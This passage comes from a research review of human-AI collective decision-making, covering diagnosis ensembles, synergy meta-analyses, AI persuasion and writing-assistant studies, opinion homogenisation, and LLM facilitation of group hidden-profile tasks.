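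Combining the answers was difficult because the physicians and LLMs gave them in free text, and one disease can have many names. A program standardised the wording and looked for an entry with the same words in SNOMED CT, a medical vocabulary that lists synonyms under a single code. This matched 84 per cent of the physicians' diagnoses and 78 per cent of the LLMs'. For the rest, a language model trained on medical texts picked the entry closest in meaning. When Zöller and colleagues ran this second method on diagnoses the first had already matched, the two agreed 99.4 per cent of the time.

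Each diagnosis then earned points for its place on a list: 1 for first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on. Suppose a physician lists heart failure first and a blood clot in the lung second, while an LLM lists the clot first and pneumonia second. With equal weights, the clot gets 1.5 points, heart failure 1 and pneumonia 0.5, so the clot tops the merged list. The study used unequal weights. A member gained weight for each correct answer, and gained more if the others were wrong. Zöller and colleagues learned the weights on a fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest. Each LLM had its own weight, but the physicians shared one because many of them had diagnosed only a few cases.

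The mixed groups were the most accurate. One physician combined with one LLM did better than either alone, and adding more physicians helped further. Adding either of the two best LLMs to a group of physicians improved accuracy more than adding another physician did. Even the weakest LLM, which was less accurate than the average physician, usually helped a little.

Single physicians left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 49 per cent of cases, and single LLMs in 34 to 54 per cent. This comparison is slightly unfair to the physicians, who could submit just one diagnosis, while the LLMs always gave five. Groups of five physicians without AI missed the correct diagnosis in 22 per cent of cases. The five LLMs pooled outperformed 85 per cent of the physicians, but adding physicians to them raised accuracy further.

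Physicians and LLMs complemented each other because they often failed on different cases. When an LLM missed the correct diagnosis, a single physician listed it 30 to 38 per cent of the time, depending on the LLM, and a group of five did so 55 to 65 per cent of the time. Physicians found the correct diagnosis in 51 per cent of all cases, so the cases an LLM missed were also harder for them. The LLMs were less useful to groups of physicians, supplying only 17 to 32 per cent of the diagnoses that five physicians had missed.

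The open-ended questions also helped. SNOMED CT contains more than 83,000 disorders, so wrong answers are spread across many diagnoses, while correct answers match. On a yes-or-no question, everyone who is wrong gives the same answer.

A computer formed these groups by merging answers from people who had never met. The platform's editors may also favour instructive cases over very common or very difficult ones. Zöller and colleagues think the improvement they measured is probably the most that clinics could expect. All five LLMs are now well out of date, which matters because the best-performing LLM gained the least when physicians were added.

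### Why advice usually falls short of synergy

In most experiments, people working with AI have not outperformed the better of the two working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare results measured on different scales, they used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is medium. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

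On decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, the combinations did worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.27). On creation tasks, such as writing text or making images, they seemed to do better (g = 0.19), but with only 34 comparisons this could be due to chance. The relative strength of the partners mattered more than the type of task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

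Two tasks from one of the experiments, by Cabrera and co-authors, illustrate the difference. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time in both. Working alone, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy. With the AI they reached 69 per cent, so they would have done better by always accepting its answers. They classified pictures of birds with 81 per cent accuracy on their own and 90 per cent with the AI. In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the meta-analysis, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when the AI is wrong.

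Their baseline is demanding, because a group often does not know beforehand whether its members or the AI will be more accurate. Most of the experiments also predate the leading LLMs and used simple classifiers, as *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cautions. But *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found the same pattern in newer research on generative AI, using AI agents to search and read the literature. This produced 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The margin of error of this synergy estimate overlaps with that of the earlier one, so there is no clear sign that combinations have become worse. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task,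 but this is a correlation across very different experiments.

Medical trials show the same gap. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews three randomised trials. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In the other two, on managing patients' care and on diagnosis, AI helped the physicians, but they did not clearly outperform the AI alone. In *RareLens* (2026), a study of rare diseases, physicians also improved with a model's help but were still less accurate than the model alone.

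### Asking people before they see the AI's answer

The physicians in Zöller's study never saw the LLMs' answers, whereas those in the trials did. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters, using ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting fake videos. They proposed that a person and an AI answer separately. If the two agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. Berger and colleagues simulated this procedure using answers people had given without AI, and compared its accuracy with that of people who had received the AI's advice. The procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

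Advised people rarely changed their minds. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, they adopted its answer only 34 per cent of the time, while an independent tiebreaker chose its answer 71 per cent of the time. When the AI was wrong, they kept their own correct answer in 80 per cent of cases, while the tiebreaker rejected the AI's answer in only 47 per cent. The tiebreaker procedure was still more accurate overall because the AI was right 77 per cent of the time, but when the AI was wrong, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate than advised people. It also needed a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the task.

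The procedure gives the same result as a majority vote among two people and the AI. If their errors are independent, each person is right with probability p and the AI with probability a, the vote beats the AI alone only if

a < p²/(p² + (1 − p)²).

Above this limit, the AI is more likely to be right than two people who agree against it. The limit is 0.90 for p = 0.75, but only 0.69 for p = 0.6. So as AI improves, people can keep contributing only if there are more of them, they become more competent, or they do well on the questions the AI gets wrong.

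Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found that lay people added little to an AI's accuracy. They compared more than 420 online participants with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, on questions that included general knowledge, long documents and detecting deception. A program chose between the AI's answer and the people's based on how confident each was. The program was right 69.3 per cent of the time, against 68.9 per cent for the AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 per cent of the questions, so even a perfect choice between them would have reached only about 78 per cent. The program fell well short of that because the AI was about as confident when wrong as when right.

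The studies by Zöller and Xu used different people, questions and models, so they do not show how fast the human contribution is shrinking. A weaker member can still be useful, because a less accurate forecaster whose errors are different can add more than a better one who repeats what the group already has (*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, 2026). The result also depends on how the answers are combined. In *Wisdom from Diversity* (2025), plain averages of human and LLM answers performed between the all-human and all-LLM groups, while more selective combinations did better than both.

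### What shared errors cost a committee

In *Tool and tutor?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the harm from correlated errors at a Chinese teaching hospital, where 336 medical trainees with no experience of reading scans learned to diagnose lung cancer. After a lecture and a workshop on ten cases, each trainee judged 30 chest scans, half of which showed malignant growths. The researchers randomly assigned the trainees to four groups, which had AI assistance during the workshop, while judging the 30 scans, at both stages or at neither. The AI showed how likely a growth was to be malignant, and by itself classified 25 of the 30 scans correctly.

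He and his colleagues then formed every possible committee of three within each group and took each committee's majority vote. The dependence penalty is how far the result fell short of what three equally accurate people would achieve if their errors were independent.

| AI assistance | One trainee | Majority of three | Expected if independent | Dependence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.678 | 0.705 | 0.756 | 0.051 |
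| Workshop only | 0.710 | 0.733 | 0.797 | 0.064 |
| While judging only | 0.755 | 0.826 | 0.849 | 0.023 |
| Both | 0.813 | 0.888 | 0.908 | 0.020 |

Without AI, voting improved accuracy by only about a third as much as it would have if the trainees' errors had been independent (0.027 instead of 0.078). The trainees did not confer, but they had heard the same lecture and found the same scans hard. AI assistance in the workshop made each trainee more accurate but slightly increased this shortfall, perhaps because they all learned from the same annotated examples.

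AI assistance during the judging reduced the penalty by more than half, even though everyone consulted the same system. The AI corrected many of the mistakes that trainees had in common, and when it was wrong, they disagreed with it about two-thirds of the time. A shared AI misleads a large group when it lowers members' accuracy below 50%, which on average did not happen here.

Trainees who had AI in both phases were individually slightly less accurate than the AI alone (0.813 against 0.833), but their committees were more accurate than the AI (0.888). Voting therefore produced synergy that the typical trainee did not achieve, although the committees' lead over the AI amounts to fewer than two of the 30 scans. The hospital had told the trainees that the AI could be wrong and that the final judgement was theirs. People who expect a system to be reliable might copy it more.

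### Searching for an answer together

Hong and Page's simulations suggested that similar searchers get stuck in the same places. Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, observed this in a game where players guess a hidden word, such as "compass". After each guess, they see a score for how close its meaning is to the target's. Each game has ten rounds of ten guesses, and in most versions the player in each round sees the best guess so far and its score. Some games had only human players, and others had only Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the mixed games, each round was randomly assigned to a person or the AI, and people did not know that AI might be involved.

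The mixed groups scored highest on average. Their best guess in each round averaged 87.8 points, compared with 65.3 for the AI alone, on a scale where the target word scores about 202. Their lead over the human groups came mainly from making progress sooner, and the human groups caught up in the last two rounds.

Li and colleagues measured diversity as the proportion of different words among a game's guesses. It was 0.37 for the AI alone and 0.58 for the mixed groups. Human groups were more varied than mixed ones, and people who played all ten rounds by themselves were the most varied, at 0.86. These solo players still scored lower than people in groups, because players also had to build on good guesses. The AI stayed close to the hint in 99 per cent of its rounds, even when the hint was poor, whereas people with a poor hint tended to try something new.

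AI players did much better in mixed groups than among themselves, while people scored about the same in both. Making the AI's output more random did not help. Mixing Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 raised the score to 72.8, much less of a gain than adding people gave, and the guesses were no more varied than Gemini's own. These results concern single words and may not hold for newer models. A mixed group can also outperform a human group while exploring fewer possibilities, which matters if a minority holds the ideas it never considers.

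### What carries over to citizens

In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, a coordinator of Zöller's project says the approach can transfer to the legal system, disaster response and climate policy. In other fields too, a group probably benefits from members who make different mistakes and should collect their answers before showing them the AI's. A town could do this when it asks residents how many cars pass through the centre. But Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) warn in *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* that findings established for one kind of group task may be untested for another, and deciding on a policy differs from diagnosis in at least four ways.

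Physicians' years of training allowed them to supply diagnoses that the LLMs missed. On general questions, citizens may be more like Xu's participants, who rarely had knowledge that the AI lacked. But citizens do have local knowledge that no model has, such as which street lorries use when the main road is blocked. None of these experiments tested that kind of knowledge, so they may understate what citizens could add.

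A bigger obstacle is that a town's decisions are hard to score. Zöller and colleagues could weight members by accuracy because every case had a verified answer. A town learns the effects of a car ban years later, if at all, and never sees what would have happened under the option it rejected. Without that feedback, people have little chance to learn when to trust an AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examined the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis and found tentative signs of more synergy where participants learned whether their answers were right. AI explanations were associated with gains when participants also had this feedback, and with losses when they did not. Even if a town could measure residents' competence, weighting their votes by it would violate political equality.

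The participants also had no stake in any particular answer. He and colleagues gave prizes to the most accurate trainees, and nobody gained from calling a healthy scan malignant. By contrast, a shopkeeper who expects to lose customers has a reason to overstate the harm from a car ban, and a developer may have a reason to understate it. Pooling cancels such distortions only if they balance. A voter in a large town also has little reason to spend time checking what an AI told them, because one vote will hardly ever change the result.

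Finally, participants in the main experiments did not discuss their answers with each other. Computers merged the physicians' lists and assembled the trainees' committees, and the word-game players passed on only a guess and its score. Discussion can spread one person's mistake to everyone, but it can also bring out a fact that only one member knows, which a vote would not reveal. People may also change what they want during discussion, which scoring against known answers does not measure. Citizens' opinions may not be independent even before they start talking, because many will already have asked a chatbot about the plan.

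## AI that shapes opinions before people meet

Citizens who ask a chatbot about a plan, or use one to write to the council, bring its influence to the meeting even if no AI takes part in the discussion. That influence depends on whether the system asks questions and leaves people to find their own reasons, or supplies arguments, wording or ideas. The second kind is far more common, because most chatbots that people use at home are built to answer.

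### A chatbot that asks questions

The political theorist Robert Goodin uses "deliberation within" to mean weighing reasons and viewpoints in one's own head. In a study of citizens' juries, he and Simon Niemeyer found that members changed their minds more while gathering information and reflecting than during the formal discussion. However, the psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that human reasoning evolved for arguing with others, so that people thinking alone tend to collect support for what they already believe.

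Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, tested whether a chatbot could provide some of the missing challenge. The final sample was 1,173 people in the United States who completed the study in 391 groups of three. Each participant read a short, neutral briefing on one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasters, letting police use live facial recognition in public, or requiring people to work, study or volunteer to keep Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes.

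Participants then spent seven minutes on a randomly assigned activity, which was the same for all three members of a group. Some discussed their view with a chatbot. Others answered in writing the questions that the chatbot was meant to explore: what they thought and why, what they knew and what they were only assuming, and how an opponent might reason. The rest watched an unrelated video. Afterwards, each group discussed its policy by text for ten minutes without AI.

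The chatbot ran on Gemma 4, an open model from Google. Its instructions limited it to two or three sentences and barred it from persuading, praising or criticising. One participant told it that people who want government help should contribute to society, and later said that wealth depends on health. The chatbot asked how those two ideas fitted together. The participant found the question "somewhat circular", since nobody can work without health, and later told the group that the Medicaid rule might be unfair to people too ill to work.

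To compare the discussions, Li and colleagues adapted the Discourse Quality Index (DQI), which Steenbergen and co-authors published in 2003. The original index draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's theory of how people should argue with one another. An LLM scored every message about the policy on seven dimensions.

| Dimension | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Ignores what others said (0) | Responds to it or builds on it (1) |
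| Level of justification | Gives no reason (0) | Gives at least two fully explained reasons (3) |
| Content of justification | Appeals to one group's interests (0) | Appeals to the common good (2) |
| Respect for affected groups | Only negative remarks (0) | At least one positive remark (2) |
| Respect for others' proposals | Only negative remarks (0) | At least one positive remark (2) |
| Respect for counterarguments | Ignores them (0) | Openly values them (3) |
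| Consensus-building | Holds to a position (0) | Seeks common ground on the policy itself (2) |

Each message's scores are added up, and a group's DQI is the average of its messages' totals. A message like "I'm against it" scores low. One high-scoring message about facial recognition acknowledged the technology's advantages, but objected to scanning everyone and suggested searches backed by warrants instead.

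Groups that had used the chatbot scored higher than those that had watched the video (Cohen's d = 0.31, read the same way as Hedges' g) or done the written exercise (d = 0.27). The written exercise and video groups did not detectably differ. About 62 per cent of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group. On average, the chatbot groups scored 0.23 points more per message than the video groups, or about one extra point every four messages.

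The benefit was concentrated in the 303 groups whose members disagreed at the start, where the effects were 0.38 and 0.30. In the 88 groups without opposing views, the chatbot made no detectable difference. That seems plausible, because thinking about how an opponent might reason is most useful to someone about to meet one. But the estimate is imprecise, because it comes from 88 groups split three ways, and the benefit could be equally large there. The discussion also made the views of people in these one-sided groups more extreme, whichever activity they had done.

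The chatbot mainly affected when people reconsidered their views. During the seven minutes, 30 per cent of its users changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23 per cent of those who wrote and 17 per cent of those who watched the video. The chatbot users' ratings then moved less during the discussion than those of the video group. By the end, the average change on the seven-point scale was almost the same in all three conditions (0.73, 0.76 and 0.79), and its direction did not differ either. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot did not systematically steer people. The results are good evidence of that for this carefully instructed chatbot and these three policies, but an ordinary chatbot that answers questions might behave differently.

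### How much weight the result can bear

The same model, Gemma, guided the reflection and scored the discussions. If it gives higher scores to arguments written in its own style, people who had picked up that style would score better without deliberating any better. Li and colleagues also had Gemini 3.1 Pro score the messages, and the two models' group scores were closely correlated (0.88). But Gemini is also a Google model and may have a similar bias.

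Human raters also scored 108 messages. Their totals correlated with Gemma's at 0.70, although the two totals matched exactly for only 15 per cent of the messages both judged relevant. Their scores for respect for affected groups had almost no correlation with Gemma's. The DQI therefore seems usable as a rough ranking, but 36 messages from each condition are too few to show whether Gemma overrated the chatbot's users in particular.

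Extra information might also explain part of the gain. When users asked for a fact, the chatbot suggested that they search for it, and its users more often reported looking things up. The sessions were short, and the participants were paid strangers. In a real meeting, only some people would have prepared.

Finally, the DQI measures how people talk, so a group can score well by giving elaborate reasons for a poor decision. It also scores messages one at a time, so it wouldn't show whether the chatbot had led every group to the same few considerations.

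### Chatbots that argue for a position

A campaign can instruct a chatbot to argue for its side. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 LLMs and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after chatting, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

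Telling the models only to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinions by 8.3 points on average. Telling them to concentrate on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added only about 0.4 points. Conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41 and 52 per cent more persuasive, respectively, than a 200-word message from the same model. A month after chatting with GPT-4o, participants retained 36 to 42 per cent of the initial shift.

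The researchers made a small open model roughly as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. They trained a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, then used it to choose among at least twelve candidates at each turn. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9. But the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. One possible reason is that a model prompted to give more and more facts runs out of true ones. David Rand, who worked on the study, said in the Science News article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies are not more compelling than truth.

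Studies disagree on whether conversation makes AI more persuasive. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages about controversial American issues were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The finding on tailoring is consistent with the small effect in the British experiments, but the finding on interaction conflicts with their results, possibly because the experiments used different issues and forms of interaction.

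Chatbots can also influence preferences between candidates. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, had an AI argue for one of the two leading candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections. The AI shifted preferences more than video advertisements typically do. According to a summary of the paper, about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out, so the effect might differ in an ordinary campaign.

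Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with skilled human persuaders, including the best performers from an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, and the researchers paid them to prepare. The table gives opinion shifts in points on a 100-point scale, compared with a non-political chat.

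| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead seems to come from the amount of information it can produce. It replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Conditions with more claims, whether human or AI, were more persuasive. But the limit changed speed and length together, so it doesn't prove that the number of claims was the cause.

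Participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether participants thought their partner had made things up, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. This makes it harder to decide what counts as steering. A resident who changes their mind because a chatbot mentions a relevant, true fact has acted on a reason of their own. But if a false claim would have persuaded them just as well, the change is little evidence that their new opinion is better founded.

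When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The larger short-term effects matter more for a town meeting, which might take place the week after residents consult a chatbot. But reaching those residents could be difficult, because the conversations typically lasted 14 minutes and few people would spend that long with a campaign's chatbot unless someone paid them.

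Changing opinions is also different from getting people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with an AI raised the share of people signing a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. Yet the conversations that changed attitudes the most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Learning something new was associated with changes in attitude but not with signing. An AI might therefore get many people to support a plan in a consultation without making the public more favourable to it.

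### Writing assistants that change opinions, or how they appear

An AI can also influence people who only want help with their writing. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Those whose AI assistant favoured one side were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with that side as people who wrote without AI, and were more likely to hold that opinion afterwards.

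Sterling Williams-Ceci and her colleagues extended this to political questions in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, with 2,582 participants. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing in education and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The researchers deliberately biased the assistant's suggestions, and participants' attitudes moved towards its position. The shift was about half a point on a five-point scale, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*.

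According to Scientific American, even participants who used none of the suggested text shifted their opinions. The influence therefore cannot come only from people adopting a view because they wrote it down. Most participants did not notice the bias, and warning them about it made no meaningful difference. These experiments show that a biased assistant can shift opinions, but not how biased everyday assistants are on any particular local question.

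An AI assistant may also misrepresent a writer's opinion without changing it. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 people in the United Kingdom wrote paragraphs on political issues. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version from the writer's rating, bullet points or full paragraph, and the writer could edit that version. About 10,000 readers judged the paragraphs without knowing that AI might be involved.

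On 100-point scales, the AI-assisted paragraphs made their writers seem more extreme (by 4.5 points) and more confident (by 7.8). They also made writers seem more alike, because those who seemed unsure in their own words seemed much more confident with AI, while those who already seemed confident changed little. If residents exchange such statements before a meeting, they may expect firmer opposition than they will find, and they lose a useful sign of who is still undecided.

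Letting writers check the text did little to prevent this. They edited only 23 per cent of the AI's paragraphs, mostly lightly, and preferred the AI version to their own 63 per cent of the time. In a follow-up experiment, warnings changed neither how much writers edited nor how often they preferred the AI version. The researchers then used a program to pick the draft, out of several, that best preserved the writer's apparent position. This roughly halved the exaggeration, but the share of writers who preferred the AI version fell from 59 to 49 per cent. Readers tend to see clear, confident writing as more extreme, so it is hard to remove the exaggeration writers dislike without also losing the clarity and confidence they like.

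### Whether relying on AI weakens reasoning

People who let an AI do their thinking may get less practice at it themselves. Psychologists use the term "cognitive offloading" for handing a mental task to a tool. Li and colleagues cite several studies that link reliance on AI to offloading and weaker reasoning. In one of these, by Stadler and co-authors, LLMs reduced students' mental effort but made their scientific inquiry shallower. Li and colleagues also cite research suggesting that the outcome depends on how people use the AI.

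The persuasion and writing experiments do not test for a lasting loss of skill. That would require taking the AI away later and comparing its users' reasoning with that of similar people who never had it. Li's experiment comes closer because participants had to argue without AI, but only minutes after using it. They gave better justifications than people who had reflected in writing, though the chatbot had been designed to make them do the reasoning.

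The written exercise had one advantage. In it, 42 per cent of participants admitted a gap in their knowledge, compared with 22 per cent of chatbot users, largely because everyone who did the exercise was asked about such gaps. These admissions did not lead to better discussion, but they could still help a group decide whether it needs to hear from an expert.

### Better contributions, less variety

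AI may make people's contributions more alike even if it improves each one. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews evidence of this and traces it to how LLMs work. Models learn to predict probable text, so they favour common patterns over rare ones, and their training data overrepresents English-speaking and better-off populations. People then absorb these patterns and repeat them in their own writing, which may become training data.

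The review covers language, viewpoints and ways of reasoning. It cites studies finding that style is less varied on Reddit and in scientific writing, and that college essays by LLMs resemble those of affluent applicants. Models asked to imitate a social group often capture its average opinion but miss the range within it. However, much of this evidence is about the models' output or people's writing style, rather than people's opinions. Two residents could write to the council in almost the same style and still oppose a car ban for different reasons.

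Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, separated AI help with ideas from AI help with wording. They asked 644 people to invent metaphors for experiences such as sitting through a boring class, and to explain each one briefly. One group worked without AI, a second could use metaphors and explanations suggested by GPT-4o, and a third wrote their own metaphors and received AI suggestions only for the explanations. About half of the participants were native English speakers.

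The researchers converted each metaphor into numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar it was to the average of the others on the same topic, so a higher score means less variety. Without AI, the scores were 0.421 for native speakers and 0.398 for non-native speakers. When AI supplied ideas, they rose to 0.457 and 0.451, and the non-native speakers' advantage in variety was no longer detectable. When AI helped only with the explanations, the scores stayed close to those without AI, at 0.426 and 0.409, but the explanations themselves became more alike.

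Dong and Yakura also had three LLMs imitate the writers, using details such as age, education and first language. Every simulated pool was less varied than every human one, including the pool from people who had received AI ideas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest, with about 75 per cent of the variety of people working without AI. Making the models' output more random increased variety only up to a point, and at the one setting that went further, about one word in seven was gibberish.

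Yet individual writers had good reason to accept the AI's ideas. Independent raters, who did not know how each metaphor had been written, scored native speakers' metaphors 4.8 points higher on a 100-point scale for novelty and surprise when AI had supplied ideas. Ratings for aptness and explanation rose by 3 to 4 points for both native and non-native speakers. A metaphor can seem original to someone who reads only a few, even if many other writers have used something similar.

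Suppose a council consults 200 residents about a town centre, and there are 100 possible suggestions. If each resident independently thinks of one, with all 100 equally likely, the council can expect to receive about 87 different suggestions. If half the residents instead choose from the same five AI suggestions, it can expect about 65. If everybody does, it will receive at most five, even though each resident may be sending in a better suggestion than they would have without AI.

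No single resident has much reason to avoid using the AI. When all the others think for themselves, there is only about a one in seven chance that nobody else would mention that resident's idea. The town therefore loses little when one resident switches to the AI, but a great deal when everyone does. In reality, some ideas are more likely than others, and the most valuable may be ones that only a few residents could have.

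Inventing metaphors is very different from choosing a policy, so the size of the loss may differ too. But the experiment suggests letting people write down their own ideas before AI helps with the wording. Dong and Yakura also found signs that non-native speakers contributed more varied ideas when they worked with the AI in their own language and translated at the end, although the writers chose which language to use. Using models from several companies would probably help less, because different models tend to give similar answers to open-ended questions.

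Organisers who follow this order would still need to keep each resident's original text. Röttger and colleagues found that even when an AI was asked only to improve a finished paragraph, readers formed a different impression of the person who wrote it.

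## AI that facilitates the discussion

When residents meet, they have yet to share much of what they know, even if a chatbot has helped them reflect beforehand. A facilitator tries to bring that knowledge into the discussion. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between process and content interventions. In a process intervention, the facilitator keeps time, invites quiet members to speak or summarises what people have said. In a content intervention, the facilitator adds a judgement, such as recommending an option. Researchers usually restrict AI facilitators to process interventions so that the group keeps control of the decision.

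Groups need help because their discussions go wrong in predictable ways. Members spend more time on facts that everyone already has than on facts that only one of them has, partly because more people can bring up a shared fact. If each person has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all five members of a group has a probability of 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83 of coming up, compared with 0.3 for a fact known to only one. People also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer. Unequal speaking keeps out more information, because the group doesn't hear what silent members know. Discussions also suffer when a group settles on a favourite before comparing it with the alternatives.

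Professional facilitators are expensive. Alsobay and colleagues looked up 316 American facilitators on a booking website and found that the middle half charged between $1,500 and $3,000 a day. That is too much for most local meetings, let alone for the mass deliberation that Landemore proposes.

### A decision whose facts are scattered

Psychologists study these failures with the hidden-profile task, which Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985. A group has to choose the best of several options, but each member has only some of the facts, and the best option becomes clear only when members combine them.

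Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked groups of three to choose among three candidates for a university post. Each candidate had ten ratings, on qualities such as publications and teaching, and the correct choice was the candidate with the most "exceptional" ratings. For each candidate, all three members saw the same four ratings, and each member saw two more that the others did not. The table shows the number of exceptional ratings.

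| Who sees the ratings | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (four ratings) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Only participant 1 (two ratings) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Only participant 2 (two ratings) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Only participant 3 (two ratings) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All ten ratings | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Candidate A is the best, but only participant 1 has reason to think so at the start. Participant 2 sees three exceptional ratings for B, and participant 3 sees three for C. To get the right answer, the participants have to name the specific ratings. If they only add up the number of exceptional ratings each of them can see, they count the public ones three times, and C wins with 7 against 6 for A and 5 for B.

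### How the AI decides when to speak

Córdova and colleagues built a facilitator that could summarise the discussion, nudge a quiet member, or play devil's advocate by arguing for an alternative to the group's favourite. It used OpenAI's GPT-5 in two separate roles, as an evaluator that judged whether to intervene and as a generator that wrote the message.

1. The system checks the group's text chat for new messages every ten seconds.
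2. When it finds one, the evaluator reads the conversation and scores each of the three interventions from 0 to 100 for how helpful it would be at that moment.
3. If the highest score is 70 or less, the system does nothing. If it is above 70, the generator writes a message of that type, in fewer than 75 words.
4. The system checks the chat again. If someone has posted in the meantime, it discards the message and starts over with the updated conversation. Otherwise it sends the message.

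The evaluator's instructions list cues for each score. The score for a summary should rise when people are discussing several things in parallel or ask what they have covered. The score for a nudge should rise when someone has been silent for the last eight to ten messages or has spoken only in general terms, and the score for a devil's advocate should rise when people agree quickly without objections. All three scores should be low when the discussion has just started or when the AI has recently made the same kind of intervention. For example, if participant 3 has said nothing for ten messages while the other two compare A and B, the evaluator might give a summary 55, a nudge 85 and a devil's advocate 30. The generator would then write a friendly request to participant 3.

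The instructions describe scores of 60 to 70 as a "moderate need" and 80 to 100 as a "strong need", so the threshold keeps the AI quiet unless there is a good reason for it to speak. Córdova and colleagues chose this value using the scoring guide and pilot conversations, but did not compare different thresholds in the experiment.

The facilitator did not have the candidates' ratings or information about which candidate was correct. But the prompt for the facilitator that addressed the whole group listed the categories each participant had private information about, so it could identify participant 1 as the person to ask about teaching. A facilitator at a town meeting would rarely know in advance who holds which facts.

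### More correct decisions, by an uncertain margin

Córdova and colleagues randomly assigned 138 three-person groups (414 people) to three conditions. Some groups had no facilitator, some had one that posted to the whole group, and in the rest each member had an AI assistant that only they could see. Members chatted for at least five minutes and then voted individually. A group succeeded only if all three members voted for candidate A, which earned each of them a bonus.

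Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups succeeded (32.6 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 21 to 47 per cent). With each of the two kinds of AI facilitation, 26 of 46 did (56.5 per cent, with an interval of 42 to 70 per cent). The odds of success were 2.69 times as high with AI as without it. When Córdova and colleagues pooled the two AI conditions, the interval around this ratio ran from 1.28 to 5.64. If the true success rate without AI were exactly 32.6 per cent, the rate with AI would be between about 38 and 73 per cent. The experiment is good evidence that this facilitator helped with this task, but the benefit could be small or very large.

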